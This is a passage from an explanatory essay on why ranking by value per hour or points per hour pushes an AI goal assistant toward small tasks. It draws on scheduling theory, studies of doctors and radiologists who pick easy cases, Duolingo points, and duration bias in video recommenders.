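- The methods describe nine-point scales for satisfaction, while the results use a scale from −3 to 3, which would normally have seven points.

None of these changes the direction of the main finding, but they are a reason not to lean on the exact numbers.

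A replication would be more informative than further analysis of these figures, but none seems to have appeared. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Lieder's group was based, lists the 2022 experiment and a 2023 paper on the theory of goal-setting, but no second test of the assistant.

Later researchers have mostly taken up the point about autonomy. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, cite the experiment as evidence that "optimal" goals from an AI can undermine motivation when people feel the goals are imposed on them. But motivation was just as low after random suggestions, so the attempt to optimise can't have caused the drop. Schimpf and colleagues' own trial, with 543 participants, tested whether chatbots help people state a goal more precisely and plan for it. Each participant settled on a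 single goal without help choosing it, and they leave the question of which goal to pursue to future research.

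## Why value per hour favours small goals, and when it is the right rule

Users in the 2022 experiment may have misjudged their hours or their values, but dividing by hours favours small goals even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the woman with the novel draws up a new list, and her estimates are as good as anyone could make them:

| Goal | Value (novel = 100) | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
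| Write a novel | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Learn conversational Spanish | 40 | 600 | 0.067 |
| Make a will | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Learn to juggle | 3 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Clear the inbox | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The table lists the goals in order of value. Ranked by value per hour, the inbox comes first, followed by the will, Spanish, the novel and juggling. Some of this is sensible. The will deserves a high place because it takes about a day and could spare her family a lot of trouble, and a hundred hours of juggling is a poor use of time on either ranking. But the inbox's value per hour is 40 times the novel's.

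She can't correct this by changing the values. The novel would need a value above 4,000 to outrank the inbox, but the application fixes the life goal at 100. The inbox can't go lower because it is already at 1, the bottom of the scale.

### Values have a ceiling and hours don't

The same problem affects any long goal. A goal that needs T hours has a value of at most 100, so its value per hour is at most 100/T. A goal that needs t hours has a value of at least 1, so its value per hour is at least 1/t. The shorter goal must therefore rank higher whenever 1/t is greater than 100/T, which is the same as:

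t < T/100

For the novel, T is 2,000, so every goal that takes less than 20 hours outranks it, however little that goal matters to her. The 20-hour limit is for goals with the lowest possible value, and the limit is higher for more valuable goals. A goal with a value of 10 outranks the novel if it takes less than 200 hours.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) describes a related failure, in which a measure has a maximum but the thing it measures doesn't. For example, a camera can record brightness only up to a limit, and any differences between its readings beyond that limit are random noise. Goals at the top of a 1-to-100 value scale have the same problem, except that the differences in their points per hour come from the hours they take.

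Logarithms show how much each quantity contributes to the ranking. In base 10, a difference of 1 between two logarithms means a factor of ten, and division becomes subtraction:

log(value per hour) = log(value) − log(hours)

| Goal | log(value) | log(hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the inbox | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Make a will | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learn conversational Spanish | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
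| Write a novel | 2.0 | 3.3 | −1.3 |
| Learn to juggle | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

In a ranking by value per hour, whichever of value and hours varies by the larger factor has more influence on the order. If every goal took equally long, the ranking would follow value exactly, and if every goal had the same value, the shortest would come first. On a scale from 1 to 100, values can differ by a factor of at most 100. The hours on this list differ by a factor of about 4,000, and the application sets no limit on them.

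The ranking does worse than random choice when hours grow faster than value, so that a goal worth ten times as much typically takes more than ten times as long. A wide spread of hours isn't enough, because if hours were unrelated to value, the score would still tend to rise weakly with value. On the woman's list, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of value and hours shows a goal worth ten times as much taking about 36 times as long. If users' unpublished lists in 2022 looked like this, that would explain why random picks did better.

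### Errors that help short goals

Users may understate the differences between very valuable goals even before the rating scale compresses them. Lieder and colleagues cite a 1997 study of how people value human lives, by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, as evidence that people are less sensitive to differences between large values. The 2022 experiment didn't test whether this holds for personal goals, so applying it to them is a guess.

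If it does hold, the effect could be large. Suppose the novel matters to the woman 10,000 times as much as the inbox, but the number she gives is the square root of that ratio, which is 100. With her true values, the novel would be worth 5 per hour and the inbox 2, so the novel would rank first by value per hour. With her stated values, the inbox's value per hour is 40 times the novel's, because the square root shrinks the ratio between the values but doesn't change the hours. A scale with no upper limit wouldn't fix this, because she would still enter 100.

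Errors in the hours matter because the application picks the top score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

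The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, although more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the first paper, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

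Value per hour divides a goal's value by its estimated hours, so an estimate that is half the true figure doubles the goal's score. Suppose five goals have the same true value per hour, and the user's estimate of each goal's hours is independently equally likely to be half or double the true figure. The top-scoring goal will be one whose hours she underestimated unless she overestimated all five, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. So about 97% of the time, the application would recommend a goal that takes twice as long as she expects.

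It is less clear that this favours small goals in particular. One forgotten hour triples the length of a half-hour job and barely changes the time needed for a novel, so small oversights affect estimates for short goals more. But people can also misjudge the time a novel takes by a thousand hours. If users underestimated some goals that only seemed small, the curse would have pushed those goals up the ranking. Multiplying every estimate by the same 1.39 doesn't correct this, because it leaves the order of value per hour unchanged.

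The curse probably matters most when goals have nearly equal scores. If clearing the inbox really takes an hour, the will should come first, but no believable error in the estimated hours would put the novel above the inbox.

The application also ranked each goal by its best milestone. Suppose a goal is worth 40 points and takes 40 hours, or 1 point per hour. If the user splits it into four milestones of 1, 9, 10 and 20 hours, each worth 10 points, the whole goal is ranked by the first milestone's 10 points per hour, and the other 39 hours are ignored. Each extra milestone is also another chance to underestimate the time needed, so the optimizer's curse applies within goals as well as between them. Small goals still benefit most, because all their milestones are short.

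### Points per hour without deadlines

Most of the examples so far have divided the user's own values by hours. The application used points instead, which could make the problem considerably worse. The following calculation, which neither Lieder and colleagues nor Stojcheski and colleagues published, applies the rescaling formula to a simple case. It assumes that there are no deadlines, that future rewards count in full, and that every goal is worth the work it needs, so the user will eventually finish everything.

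Let each hour of work cost λ points. A task of τ hours has an immediate reward of −λτ. Finishing it also removes τ hours from the work still to do, so the extra reward f* is λτ. The formula multiplies f* by 1.1, adds the immediate reward and then adds the offset b:

points = 1.1λτ − λτ + b = b + 0.1λτ

The value of the task's own goal has disappeared. It affects only b, which depends on the combined value of all the goals and is the same for every task. Dividing by the hours gives:

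points per hour = 0.1λ + b/τ

Because the goals are worth more than the work they need, b is positive. A longer task therefore always scores lower, and the metric ranks tasks from shortest to longest.

Suppose the woman splits each of her five goals into two equal milestones, and λ is 0.01. The goals are worth 154 in total and need 2,708.5 hours, which makes b about 15.13:

| Goal | Hours per milestone | Points per milestone | Points per hour |
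|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the inbox | 0.25 | 15.13 | 60.5 |
| Make a will | 4 | 15.13 | 3.8 |
| Learn to juggle | 50 | 15.18 | 0.30 |
| Learn conversational Spanish | 300 | 15.43 | 0.051 |
| Write a novel | 1,000 | 16.13 | 0.016 |

Juggling ranked last by value per hour but now ranks ahead of both Spanish and the novel. If she could raise the novel's value to 1,000, every milestone would gain 90 points and the order would stay the same.

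The nearly equal points are reasonable in themselves. She is going to do everything on the list and nothing is due, so it hardly matters which task she does next. Dividing nearly equal points by hours puts the shortest task first.

The 1-to-100 scale may also not have made the problem worse. If the calculation describes what the application did, the application had stopped using the values before the division, so a wider scale would have made little difference.

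It is uncertain whether this describes the application, because the points program expects a deadline for every goal. Lieder and colleagues don't mention asking users for deadlines or explain what the application supplied. Deadlines can make the goals' values matter again, because a user who does the wrong task first may lose part of a goal's value. The student's list from Stojcheski and colleagues is a partial check, because the first day's points were nearly equal despite deadlines, very slight discounting and goals worth between 500 and 5,000.

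It is also uncertain which version of the program the application ran. Lieder and colleagues cite both versions as the basis for their method, but name only the one from Stojcheski and colleagues when they describe the server. The version from Consul and colleagues separates goals much more clearly. In their example, tasks for an urgent goal worth 1,000 get up to 1,574 points, while tasks for a goal the user can't finish in time get as few as −403. Dividing those points by task length still puts a task from the urgent goal first.

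Even the newer version gives tasks within a sub-goal nearly equal points. Five tasks in the same example all get about 283, although the longest takes ten times as long as the shortest. Points per hour would therefore still favour the shortest task in each sub-goal, but a goal's value and deadline would have much more influence on which sub-goal came first.

The experiment's data could settle this. If the calculation is right, the suggested goal should nearly always be the one containing the shortest milestone on the user's list.

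### Smith's rule

Dividing value by hours is provably the right rule in some situations. W. E. Smith published the proof in 1956, in one of the first papers on scheduling theory, the mathematics of deciding the order in which to do jobs. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) presents the result.

A machine has to process a set of jobs one at a time. Job j takes p hours and adds w to the total penalty for every hour until it is complete. Smith's rule orders the jobs by w/p, highest first, which gives the lowest total penalty.

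Suppose job A is worth 100 and takes 50 hours, and job B is worth 5 and takes one hour. Each job loses 1% of its original value per hour of delay, which is 1 for A and 0.05 for B. Doing B first delays A by one hour and loses 1, while doing A first delays B by 50 hours and loses 2.5. B should therefore go first, even though A is worth twenty times as much.

The general proof applies the same comparison to any two neighbouring jobs, A and B. Putting B first adds A's w times B's p to the total, and putting A first adds B's w times A's p. Dividing both amounts by the product of the two lengths gives each job's ratio, w/p, so the total is lower when the job with the higher ratio goes first. Swapping neighbours doesn't affect when any other job finishes, so swapping two that are out of ratio order always lowers the total. Only a schedule in ratio order can't be improved this way.

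If an hour's delay matters equally for every job, Smith's rule becomes "shortest first", which gives the lowest average completion time. Points per hour produced the same order in the calculation above. So the application may have been good at ordering a list to finish the average item as early as possible, but it was supposed to advise users on which goal was most important.

The rule can still work when job durations are somewhat uncertain. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a research project at Georgia Tech that ended in 1990, showed that using expected durations is nearly optimal when several machines share the work. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to some costs of delay that change over time. But people's estimates of how long their own work will take, unlike expected durations, usually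 aren't right on average.

A larger difficulty is that w is the value lost per hour of delay, but the application asked only for a goal's total value. Both measures give the same ranking if each hour of delay removes the same fraction of every goal's value. That seems unlikely for the woman's list. A novel may be just as good if she finishes it two years later, but a will is worthless if she dies before signing it.

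Software planners use a version of Smith's rule called "weighted shortest job first". The Scaled Agile Framework, a set of practices for organising software development in large companies, ranks jobs by their estimated cost of delay divided by their size. Teams estimate the cost of delay by adding scores for business value, urgency, and how much the job reduces risk or opens new opportunities. Critics object that this sum isn't a cost per week, so the proof of Smith's rule no longer applies, and that the method favours small jobs over large strategic ones. Splitting a big project into pieces can also raise the rank of its easiest piece, as it does with milestones. The method does at least score urgency separately from value, which the goal assistant didn't.

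### When there isn't time for everything

Smith's rule assumes that every job will get done. Suppose instead that only 50 hours are available for jobs A and B, and that an unfinished job is worth nothing. Doing B first earns 5 and leaves 49 hours, one too few for A, while doing A first earns 100.

Choosing goals to fit a limited number of hours is an example of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Taking goals in order of value per hour is optimal if they are divisible, so that half the work earns half the value. If goals must be completed whole, this method can do much worse than the best choice, but the loss is always less than the value of the first goal that doesn't fit. The method therefore works well when every goal is small compared with the time available, but it isn't guaranteed to when one goal would take up most of that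 time.

If the woman has 2,010 hours for her goals over the coming decade, choosing by value per hour selects the inbox, the will and Spanish. The novel no longer fits, so she learns to juggle as well. These four goals are worth 54 in total and leave about 1,300 hours unused. The best choice is the novel, the will and the inbox, worth 111. Both plans include the will and the inbox, but Spanish takes hours that the novel needs.

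She would lose half an hour to a mistake about the inbox and could then ask the application again, whereas a mistake about Spanish could leave her no time for the book.

The length of the planning period matters as much as the ranking rule. If she has 40 hours next month and counts only finished goals, no method will select the novel, because she can't finish it in that time. The points were meant to solve this by giving credit for progress towards a distant goal.

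The answer also changes if she doesn't know how much time she has. Lenstra and Shmoys give a ratio rule for jobs that pay w on completion when later payments are worth less, at a discount rate of r per hour. It puts the jobs in order of:

w / (e^(rp) − 1)

r can also stand for a constant hourly risk that she has to stop work for good. For short jobs, e^(rp) − 1 is very close to rp, so the order is the same as ranking by value per hour, with the job's total value as the numerator. If r is 0.02, she will have 50 hours on average but might have to stop at any moment. Doing B first earns an expected 41.0, compared with 38.6 for A first. She should therefore start with B if 50 hours is only an average, but with A if she knows she has exactly 50.

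This formula penalises long jobs even more than value per hour does, because e^(rp) grows faster than p. Someone who might have to stop at any time has good reason to prefer short goals. Some people's lives are like that, but most people planning a year know roughly how many free hours they will have.

Small tasks also keep arriving, whereas Smith's rule assumes that all the jobs are available at the start. Lenstra and Shmoys note that when jobs arrive over time, finding the best schedule is NP-hard even if the machine can interrupt one job for another, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds it.

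Suppose the woman has ten hours a week, and every half-hour task that arrives is worth 1, like the inbox. With no interruptions, the novel takes 200 weeks. If 15 such tasks arrive each week and she always does the one with the highest value per hour, she has 2.5 hours left for the novel, which then takes 800 weeks, or more than 15 years. If 20 arrive each week, they fill all ten hours and she never starts the novel.

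A defender of value per hour could reply that she shouldn't start the novel, because in 2,000 hours she could do 4,000 half-hour tasks, worth 4,000 by her own figures, and the novel is worth only 100. Few people would accept that clearing an inbox a hundred times is worth as much as writing a novel, though her figures imply it. Perhaps we can't simply add the values of small tasks, or perhaps 1 was too high for the inbox. A half-hour task would rank below the novel only if its value were less than 0.025, and the application didn't accept values below 1.

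## People who choose quick tasks: hospital work and language-app points

The woman with the novel could easily spend her evening on the inbox without an application telling her to. If people already tend to choose quick tasks, a recommender that favours them will strengthen a habit that its users may have hoped to break. Psychologists have found this habit in experiments, and studies of hospital doctors give some idea of the harm it does.

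### Urgent tasks and small tasks

There are often good reasons to do an urgent task before an important one. The important task may be harder, the urgent one may pay sooner and more reliably, or a person may intend to do both. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) tested whether urgency is attractive even without these reasons. In five experiments, a short window for completing a task drew people's attention to the time limit and away from the payoff, and some chose the task that paid less. The effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy. Meng Zhu told Medical Xpress (2018) that they were acting under "an illusion of expiration".

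These experiments suggest why the woman might answer email before making a will, since the email seems to need an answer today and the will has no visible deadline. They don't show that people prefer tasks with a high value per hour, because an urgent task isn't always a short one.

Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *Psychology of task management*, tested the effect of task size directly, using a game that paid people according to how well they handled several tasks at once. Players who scored low on a measure of rational thinking tended to start with the smaller tasks whether or not this was efficient, and they did worse overall. Rusou, Amar and Ayal call this the "smaller tasks trap", and the difference between players suggests that some people are more prone to it than others.

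### Emergency physicians and easy patients

Doctors in an emergency department often choose their next patient from a shared queue. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) analysed six years of these choices at one hospital and found that doctors took easier patients when they were busier. This seemed to increase the number of patients treated per shift. When the analysis accounted for patient complexity, however, the preference for easy patients was associated with lower throughput.

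A 2017 draft of the paper gives more detail, using two years of data on over 90,000 visits. It counts patients as easy if the triage nurse rated their condition as less serious, which was true of 18% of patients. For each extra patient already in a doctor's care, the odds that the doctor's next pick would be an easy patient rose by 18%. These increases compound, so five extra patients more than double the odds.

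The short-run gain came from easy visits taking less time. The draft's estimates imply that they were about 46% shorter than other visits at the average workload of 4.3 patients. This advantage shrank as doctors took on more patients and would have disappeared at around 14.

To measure the long-run loss, the researchers split the doctors in half by how strongly they tended to choose easy patients under pressure. The half with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjusting for difficulty. They also generated about 6% fewer "relative value units" per patient, which American insurers use to pay for a doctor's work.

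This compares different doctors, though, rather than following the same doctors over their careers. Slower doctors may choose easy patients because they are already falling behind, so low productivity may cause the habit rather than result from it. The published version has better evidence of a lasting effect, since it finds that doctors' speed improved less with experience of easy cases than with experience of hard ones. That makes sense if doctors learn mostly from hard cases, but it is still a correlation.

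Choosing an easier patient can be reasonable on a bad night, though the habit can be harmful. A doctor with seven patients may not have enough attention left for another complicated one, and doctors with a stronger tendency to choose easier patients had steadier treatment times.

It is less clear why busy people prefer easy tasks. The draft's laboratory study attributed the preference to feeling good about finishing a task and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause. The published version instead names fatigue and a sense of progress. Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, ran the laboratory study, and other researchers have since questioned data in some of her other work. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, the other three authors state that they never had the raw laboratory data and that she had no part in collecting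 the hospital data. The field results therefore don't depend on the laboratory study.

### Radiologists who reorder their queues

Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied doctors who could read the scans in their personal queues out of order. Across 2.4 million diagnoses, the doctors tended to move forward scans similar to the one they had just read and scans they expected to finish quickly. Experienced doctors reordered more often.

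Reordering slowed the doctors down, especially when they chose the shortest scan. Scans reached the queues at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of reordering from differences between doctors. This makes the study stronger evidence of cause than the emergency study. In one model in the paper's online appendix, taking a scan out of order adds about 9% to the reading time, and taking the shortest one out of order adds about 15%, before allowing for the doctor's experience. Health Imaging, citing a Forbes report on the study, put the overall increase at 13%. The researchers estimated that keeping to the queue could have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%.

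A likely explanation is that choosing takes time. A doctor who wants the shortest scan has to search the list for it, and the time she spends searching counts toward her total. This fits the appendix's finding that a doctor's past reordering has no detectable effect on her current speed. Smith's rule, which can justify doing short jobs first, assumes that ordering the jobs takes no time.

A goal recommender finds tasks for the user, so it would save much of the time spent looking for them. It would not solve the other problem the emergency study suggests, which is that doctors who avoid hard cases get less practice at them. Similarly, someone who does only her quickest tasks will not learn to write a novel, even if an application picks those tasks efficiently.

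### Radiologists who are paid by the scan

Some radiologists work from home for many hospitals at once and earn a fee for each scan, however long it takes. *Negative externality on service level across priority classes* (Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues, 2023) examined how these radiologists choose scans from a common pool. Quiroga told WVU Today (2023) that their choices depended on a scan's priority and its "bang for the buck". That phrase means the scan's pay relative to the work involved, which is very close to points per hour.

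According to Radiology Business, the data covered more than 2.1 million scans, 62 hospitals and 115 radiologists. Radiologists completed low-priority scans sooner when the pay was high relative to the work, mainly because they picked those scans up sooner. When more of these scans were in the pool, higher-priority scans took longer and were more likely to miss their deadlines.

The radiologists mostly delayed "expedited" scans, which have low medical urgency but may, for example, be holding up a patient's discharge. They didn't put off the most medically urgent scans. So an explicit, serious priority could override the ratio, but a moderate one often couldn't. Most personal goals, such as writing a novel, have no priority label and nobody asking when they will be finished.

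The fees were also an imperfect measure of the work. Quiroga noted a long-running dispute about mismatches between what American public insurance pays for a task and the labour it requires. If a scan's fee is too high for the work, the ratio steers radiologists towards it, just as underestimating a goal's hours moves it up the woman's list. The researchers proposed better scheduling, or having the platform hide some low-priority scans so that radiologists see the important ones first.

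### Experience points in a language app

Duolingo, a language-learning app, awards experience points for both new and review material and ranks learners on leaderboards. Suppose the woman uses an app like this for her Spanish, and every lesson earns 10 points. A lesson she already knows takes her two minutes and a new one takes eight. In 40 minutes she can earn 50 points from new lessons or 200 from repeating familiar ones, so she would climb the leaderboard faster by repeating lessons than by learning more Spanish.

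In *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) call this kind of behaviour "gamification misuse", in which users become so fixated on the rewards that they lose sight of learning. They analysed 357 posts and 30,618 comments from nine years of Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users who had experienced misuse. They found that some reasons for misuse come from the user, such as competitiveness or the fun of challenging the system, while others come from the app or other people, such as manipulative design, compulsion and following the crowd.

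The study shows that misuse happens and how users explain it, but not how common it is. About 21% of the complaints in the forum posts concerned misuse, but the researchers found those posts by searching for words such as "cheat", "harmful" and "leaderboard". The interviewees had an average of about 41,000 points after an average of six months, and all of them still described themselves as beginners or elementary learners. That is suggestive, but six months isn't long to learn a language, and the study had no comparison group of users who ignored the points.

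The to-do list algorithm has some protection against this, because it would give her almost no extra reward for repeating a lesson she has mastered. Duolingo gives points for activity, which is easier to count than progress. But an app that gave no points for revision would discourage learners from practising words they were about to forget.

### What a goal recommender could pick up from its users

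Suppose a goal recommender learns by counting each finished task as a successful suggestion. In a busy month the woman finishes thirty small jobs and no chapters. The system then suggests more small jobs, and each one she finishes counts as more evidence that the suggestions were good. Video recommenders can learn from viewing behaviour in a similar way.

The records would not show that she chose the small jobs because she was tired. A system trained on the emergency doctors' choices would likewise learn to offer easy patients to overloaded doctors, and the raw number of patients per shift would make this look like an improvement. The researchers saw the loss only after they adjusted for complexity, which they could do because a nurse had assessed every patient. A goal recommender would need a similar measure of how hard or important each goal is.

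More detailed measures of output may still favor quick tasks. *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) reports that trainee emergency doctors who saw more patients per hour saw fewer complex patients and fewer who needed admission to hospital. Yet they generated more relative value units, with an extra 0.1 patients per hour associated with 262 more units on average. A system that rewarded either patients per hour or relative value units would treat the faster trainees as the ones to imitate.

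Displaying points can strengthen the preference for quick tasks even when the system ranks tasks correctly. On the earlier house list, the spice jars have the fewest points, so someone who follows the ranking leaves them until last. But someone who wants a high score by bedtime will notice, as she would with the 2022 metric, that the jars earn the most points per hour: 10.5, compared with 6.8 for the kitchen quotes and 1.8 for the old units.

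She could also raise her score by rewriting the list. If she divides the jars into three one-hour tasks, the formula gives each one about 19 points, so the whole job is worth 58 points instead of 31.6. The total rises because the formula distributes most of the points by number of tasks, and the jars now count as three.

Points can also draw people away from low-value work, as they did in the 2019 experiment with two projects. But the more effectively points steer people, the more it matters what they reward. A private to-do list has no leaderboard, so the competitive motives that Hadi Mogavi and colleagues describe would probably be weaker.

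### Do quick wins build momentum?

Many people would defend starting with the inbox because an early success feels good and may carry them into harder work. The Seth's Blog post *The hard part first* (2023) recommends leaving the hard part until last when people need commitment to get through it, because easy successes give them momentum. It recommends doing the hard part first when the aim is to reduce risk, since a failure then wastes less time. If the woman isn't sure she can write a novel at all, she has a reason to try a difficult chapter before she buys a desk.

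The best evidence for momentum concerns progress towards a single goal. The 2017 draft describes an experiment by Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006), in which some coffee shop customers received a card that needed ten stamps and others a card that needed twelve, with two already filled in. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but the customers with the head start filled their cards faster. By analogy, a finished outline might help the woman write her first chapter. It is much less obvious that an empty inbox would, because clearing it is not progress towards the chapter.

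The 2019 assignment experiment also fits the idea, since nearly everyone who finished the first assignment finished the rest. But the assignments again belonged to one project, and the people who finished the first may have been the ones who would have finished all five anyway.

One result does support momentum across different tasks. In the draft's laboratory study, participants typed out a text and then chose between an easy and a difficult version of a word game. The reported coefficients imply that people who felt better about finishing the typing were more likely to choose the difficult version. This would be useful evidence if the laboratory data were more reliable.

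Other findings suggest the opposite. The draft cites research by Amar and colleagues (2011) in which people paid off small debts before larger ones with higher interest rates, apparently for the satisfaction of closing an account. If small wins reliably led people to what mattered most, they should have moved on to the high-interest debts sooner. Wisconsin School of Business' *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (2026) reports on a study of auditors, coauthored by Christian Peters and Bart Dierynck, which found that leaving the hardest work until later can also lower its quality.

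The draft recommends dividing hard tasks into parts with a clear finish, so that people get the satisfaction of completing something without avoiding difficult work. For the woman, one part could be a one-page outline of her novel's first chapter. A points-per-hour assistant might well suggest the outline because it is short. But once she had finished it, the assistant would compare writing the chapter with everything else on her list, and would probably rank the inbox first again.

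## Video recommenders: completion, watch time and the length of the item

The 2022 goal assistant asked its users what they valued, whereas video platforms mostly infer this from what people watch. A video's length can distort that inference, much as a goal's length distorts points per hour.

Suppose the woman with the novel takes a break and watches a 10-second clip of a skateboarding dog to the end. She then watches five minutes of a 20-minute lecture on plotting a novel.

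| Video | Length | Watch time | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog clip | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Lecture | 1,200 seconds | 300 seconds | 25% |

The clip's completion rate is four times the lecture's, but the lecture's watch time is 30 times the clip's. Completion rate favours short videos because it divides by length, as value per hour does. Each second of viewing adds 10 percentage points to the clip's completion rate and less than 0.1 to the lecture's. Watch time favours long videos because the clip can't get more than 10 seconds of watch time unless she replays it. Even if she had stopped the lecture after 11 seconds, its watch time would have been higher than the clip's.

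### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube originally designed its suggestions to increase views, so, like other click-based recommenders, they rewarded clicks even when the video wasn't what the viewer wanted. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told Business Insider about people who clicked on a video to see a punch and found a man in his living room talking about it. They then tried several other videos, and the algorithm counted every click as a success.

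In March 2012, YouTube began to favour watch time in its suggested videos. It changed its search results later that year, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported. In a post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube (2012) argued that longer viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and that it also created more opportunities to earn revenue.

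Some creators had already shortened their videos to raise the share that people watched, while others had lengthened theirs to increase watch time. YouTube advised against both. It was optimising the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next, so a short video could score well if it led people to watch others, and a long one could score badly if it dragged on and viewers left.

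Accounts of the results differ. YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views and total time both fell, while average viewing per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. On those averages, total time would have fallen only if views dropped by more than about 14%. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, so YouTube's account of total time is probably more reliable.

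### Comparing videos of similar length

Duration bias occurs when an item's length distorts a measure of viewers' interest in it. Likes and comments would largely avoid this bias, but *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that they are sparse, whereas platforms can record a watch time for every view.

*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) examines the problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Over 11 months, the app increasingly showed people longer videos. This trend can reinforce itself, because long videos then supply more of the data that trains the next version of the system.

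The researchers distinguished two effects of length. People do spend more time on longer videos, and a good prediction of watch time should reflect that. But length also influences which videos the app shows, even when they are a poor match for the viewer, and the researchers wanted to remove this second effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort past views by video length and split them into groups of equal size.
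2. Replace each watch time with its percentile within its group.
3. Train one model to predict this percentile for any viewer and video.
4. Convert the predicted percentile back into a watch time, using the figures for videos of similar length, and rank the videos by the result.

Most people finish a 10-second clip, so the woman's 10 seconds might be only at the 60th percentile for very short videos. If most people abandon long lectures within a minute, her five minutes might be at the 85th percentile for long lectures. Comparing the percentiles suggests that the lecture interested her more, but not that it interested her 30 times as much.

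The fourth step restores much of the advantage of long videos. Suppose the model predicts that her watch time will be at the 90th percentile for another dog clip and the 40th for another lecture. If the 40th percentile for lectures is 45 seconds, the lecture still ranks first, because the clip's predicted watch time can't exceed 10 seconds. This is deliberate, because Zhan and colleagues were trying to predict watch time more accurately while keeping the platform's aim of maximising it.

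The test of the method used about 1.3 billion views. A model that predicted watch time directly put 68.4% of pairs of views in the right order. Predicting percentiles without splitting the views by length raised this to 70.8%, and splitting them into 30 groups raised it to about 71.5%. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from using percentiles. The split mattered more for the size of the errors. Without it, percentile prediction made larger errors than direct prediction, but with it the errors were smaller. Using too many groups made the results worse, because each group then contained too few views.

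In a one-day live test with more than 15 million people in each group, a version of the method increased total watch time by 0.746% compared with direct prediction. That is a large gain for Kuaishou, where a typical improvement was about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The increase in watch time doesn't show that people were more satisfied.

### Corrections from 2024 to 2026

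A percentile can't show how much longer someone would have watched. Two people who finish the dog clip both have a watch time of 10 seconds, even if one was about to leave and the other would have watched for five minutes. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) proposes estimating how long a person would have kept watching if the video had been long enough.

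*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes the comparison group. It compares each watch time with other people's watch times for the same video and with the same person's watch times for videos of similar length. Suppose the woman watched more of the lecture than 90% of its viewers did, but less than she watches of 70% of similarly long videos. With equal weight on the two comparisons, the paper's formula puts the combined score at about the 70th percentile.

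On a public dataset from Kuaishou, with one standard type of model, their combined method ordered 71.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for the 2022 method and 56.8% for completion rate. But a pair counted as correct if its order matched actual watch time, the quantity they consider distorted, so completion rate was bound to do badly.

Comparing people only with other viewers of the same video can also remove useful information about the video's quality. Liu and colleagues prove that these percentiles average 50% for every video, so an excellent lecture and a terrible one get the same average score. The percentiles can show who liked a lecture more than most viewers did, but not which lecture was better.

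Length doesn't explain all the errors in watch-time prediction. In *DADF*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that a watch-time predictor overestimated short views and underestimated long ones even among videos of similar length. Some of this error is unavoidable because no model can foresee every early exit. They trained a second model to correct the predictable part and raised average time spent per device by 0.2% to 0.65% in three live tests. They don't claim to measure interest independently of length.

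*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious recent correction from Google, a model for YouTube Shorts that combines watch time, completion, likes, dislikes and other feedback. One part predicts each kind of feedback from the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part uses all the system's data on the viewer and the video to explain what remains. If someone likes nearly every video she sees, for example, one more like gives little information about that video.

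The second part produces three numbers: how much people consume, how readily they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The final ranking leaves out the second number, because people respond to videos they hate as well as ones they love.

In a 14-day test, the model raised a "viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define this metric, so it is hard to tell how closely it matches what viewers would say they enjoyed. The model predicted completion better than the old system for videos longer than a minute and worse for shorter ones. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the old system had been exploiting the high completion rates of short videos. That is plausible, but the lower accuracy on short videos could also be a side effect of the new design.

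None of these methods can show what matters to the viewer. Suppose the woman watches all of a three-minute celebrity interview and one minute of a three-minute Spanish lesson. The videos are equally long, so there is no duration bias to correct. The interview held her attention better, and a measure of interest should reflect that, but she may still want more Spanish lessons and fewer interviews.

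### Two selves with one viewing history

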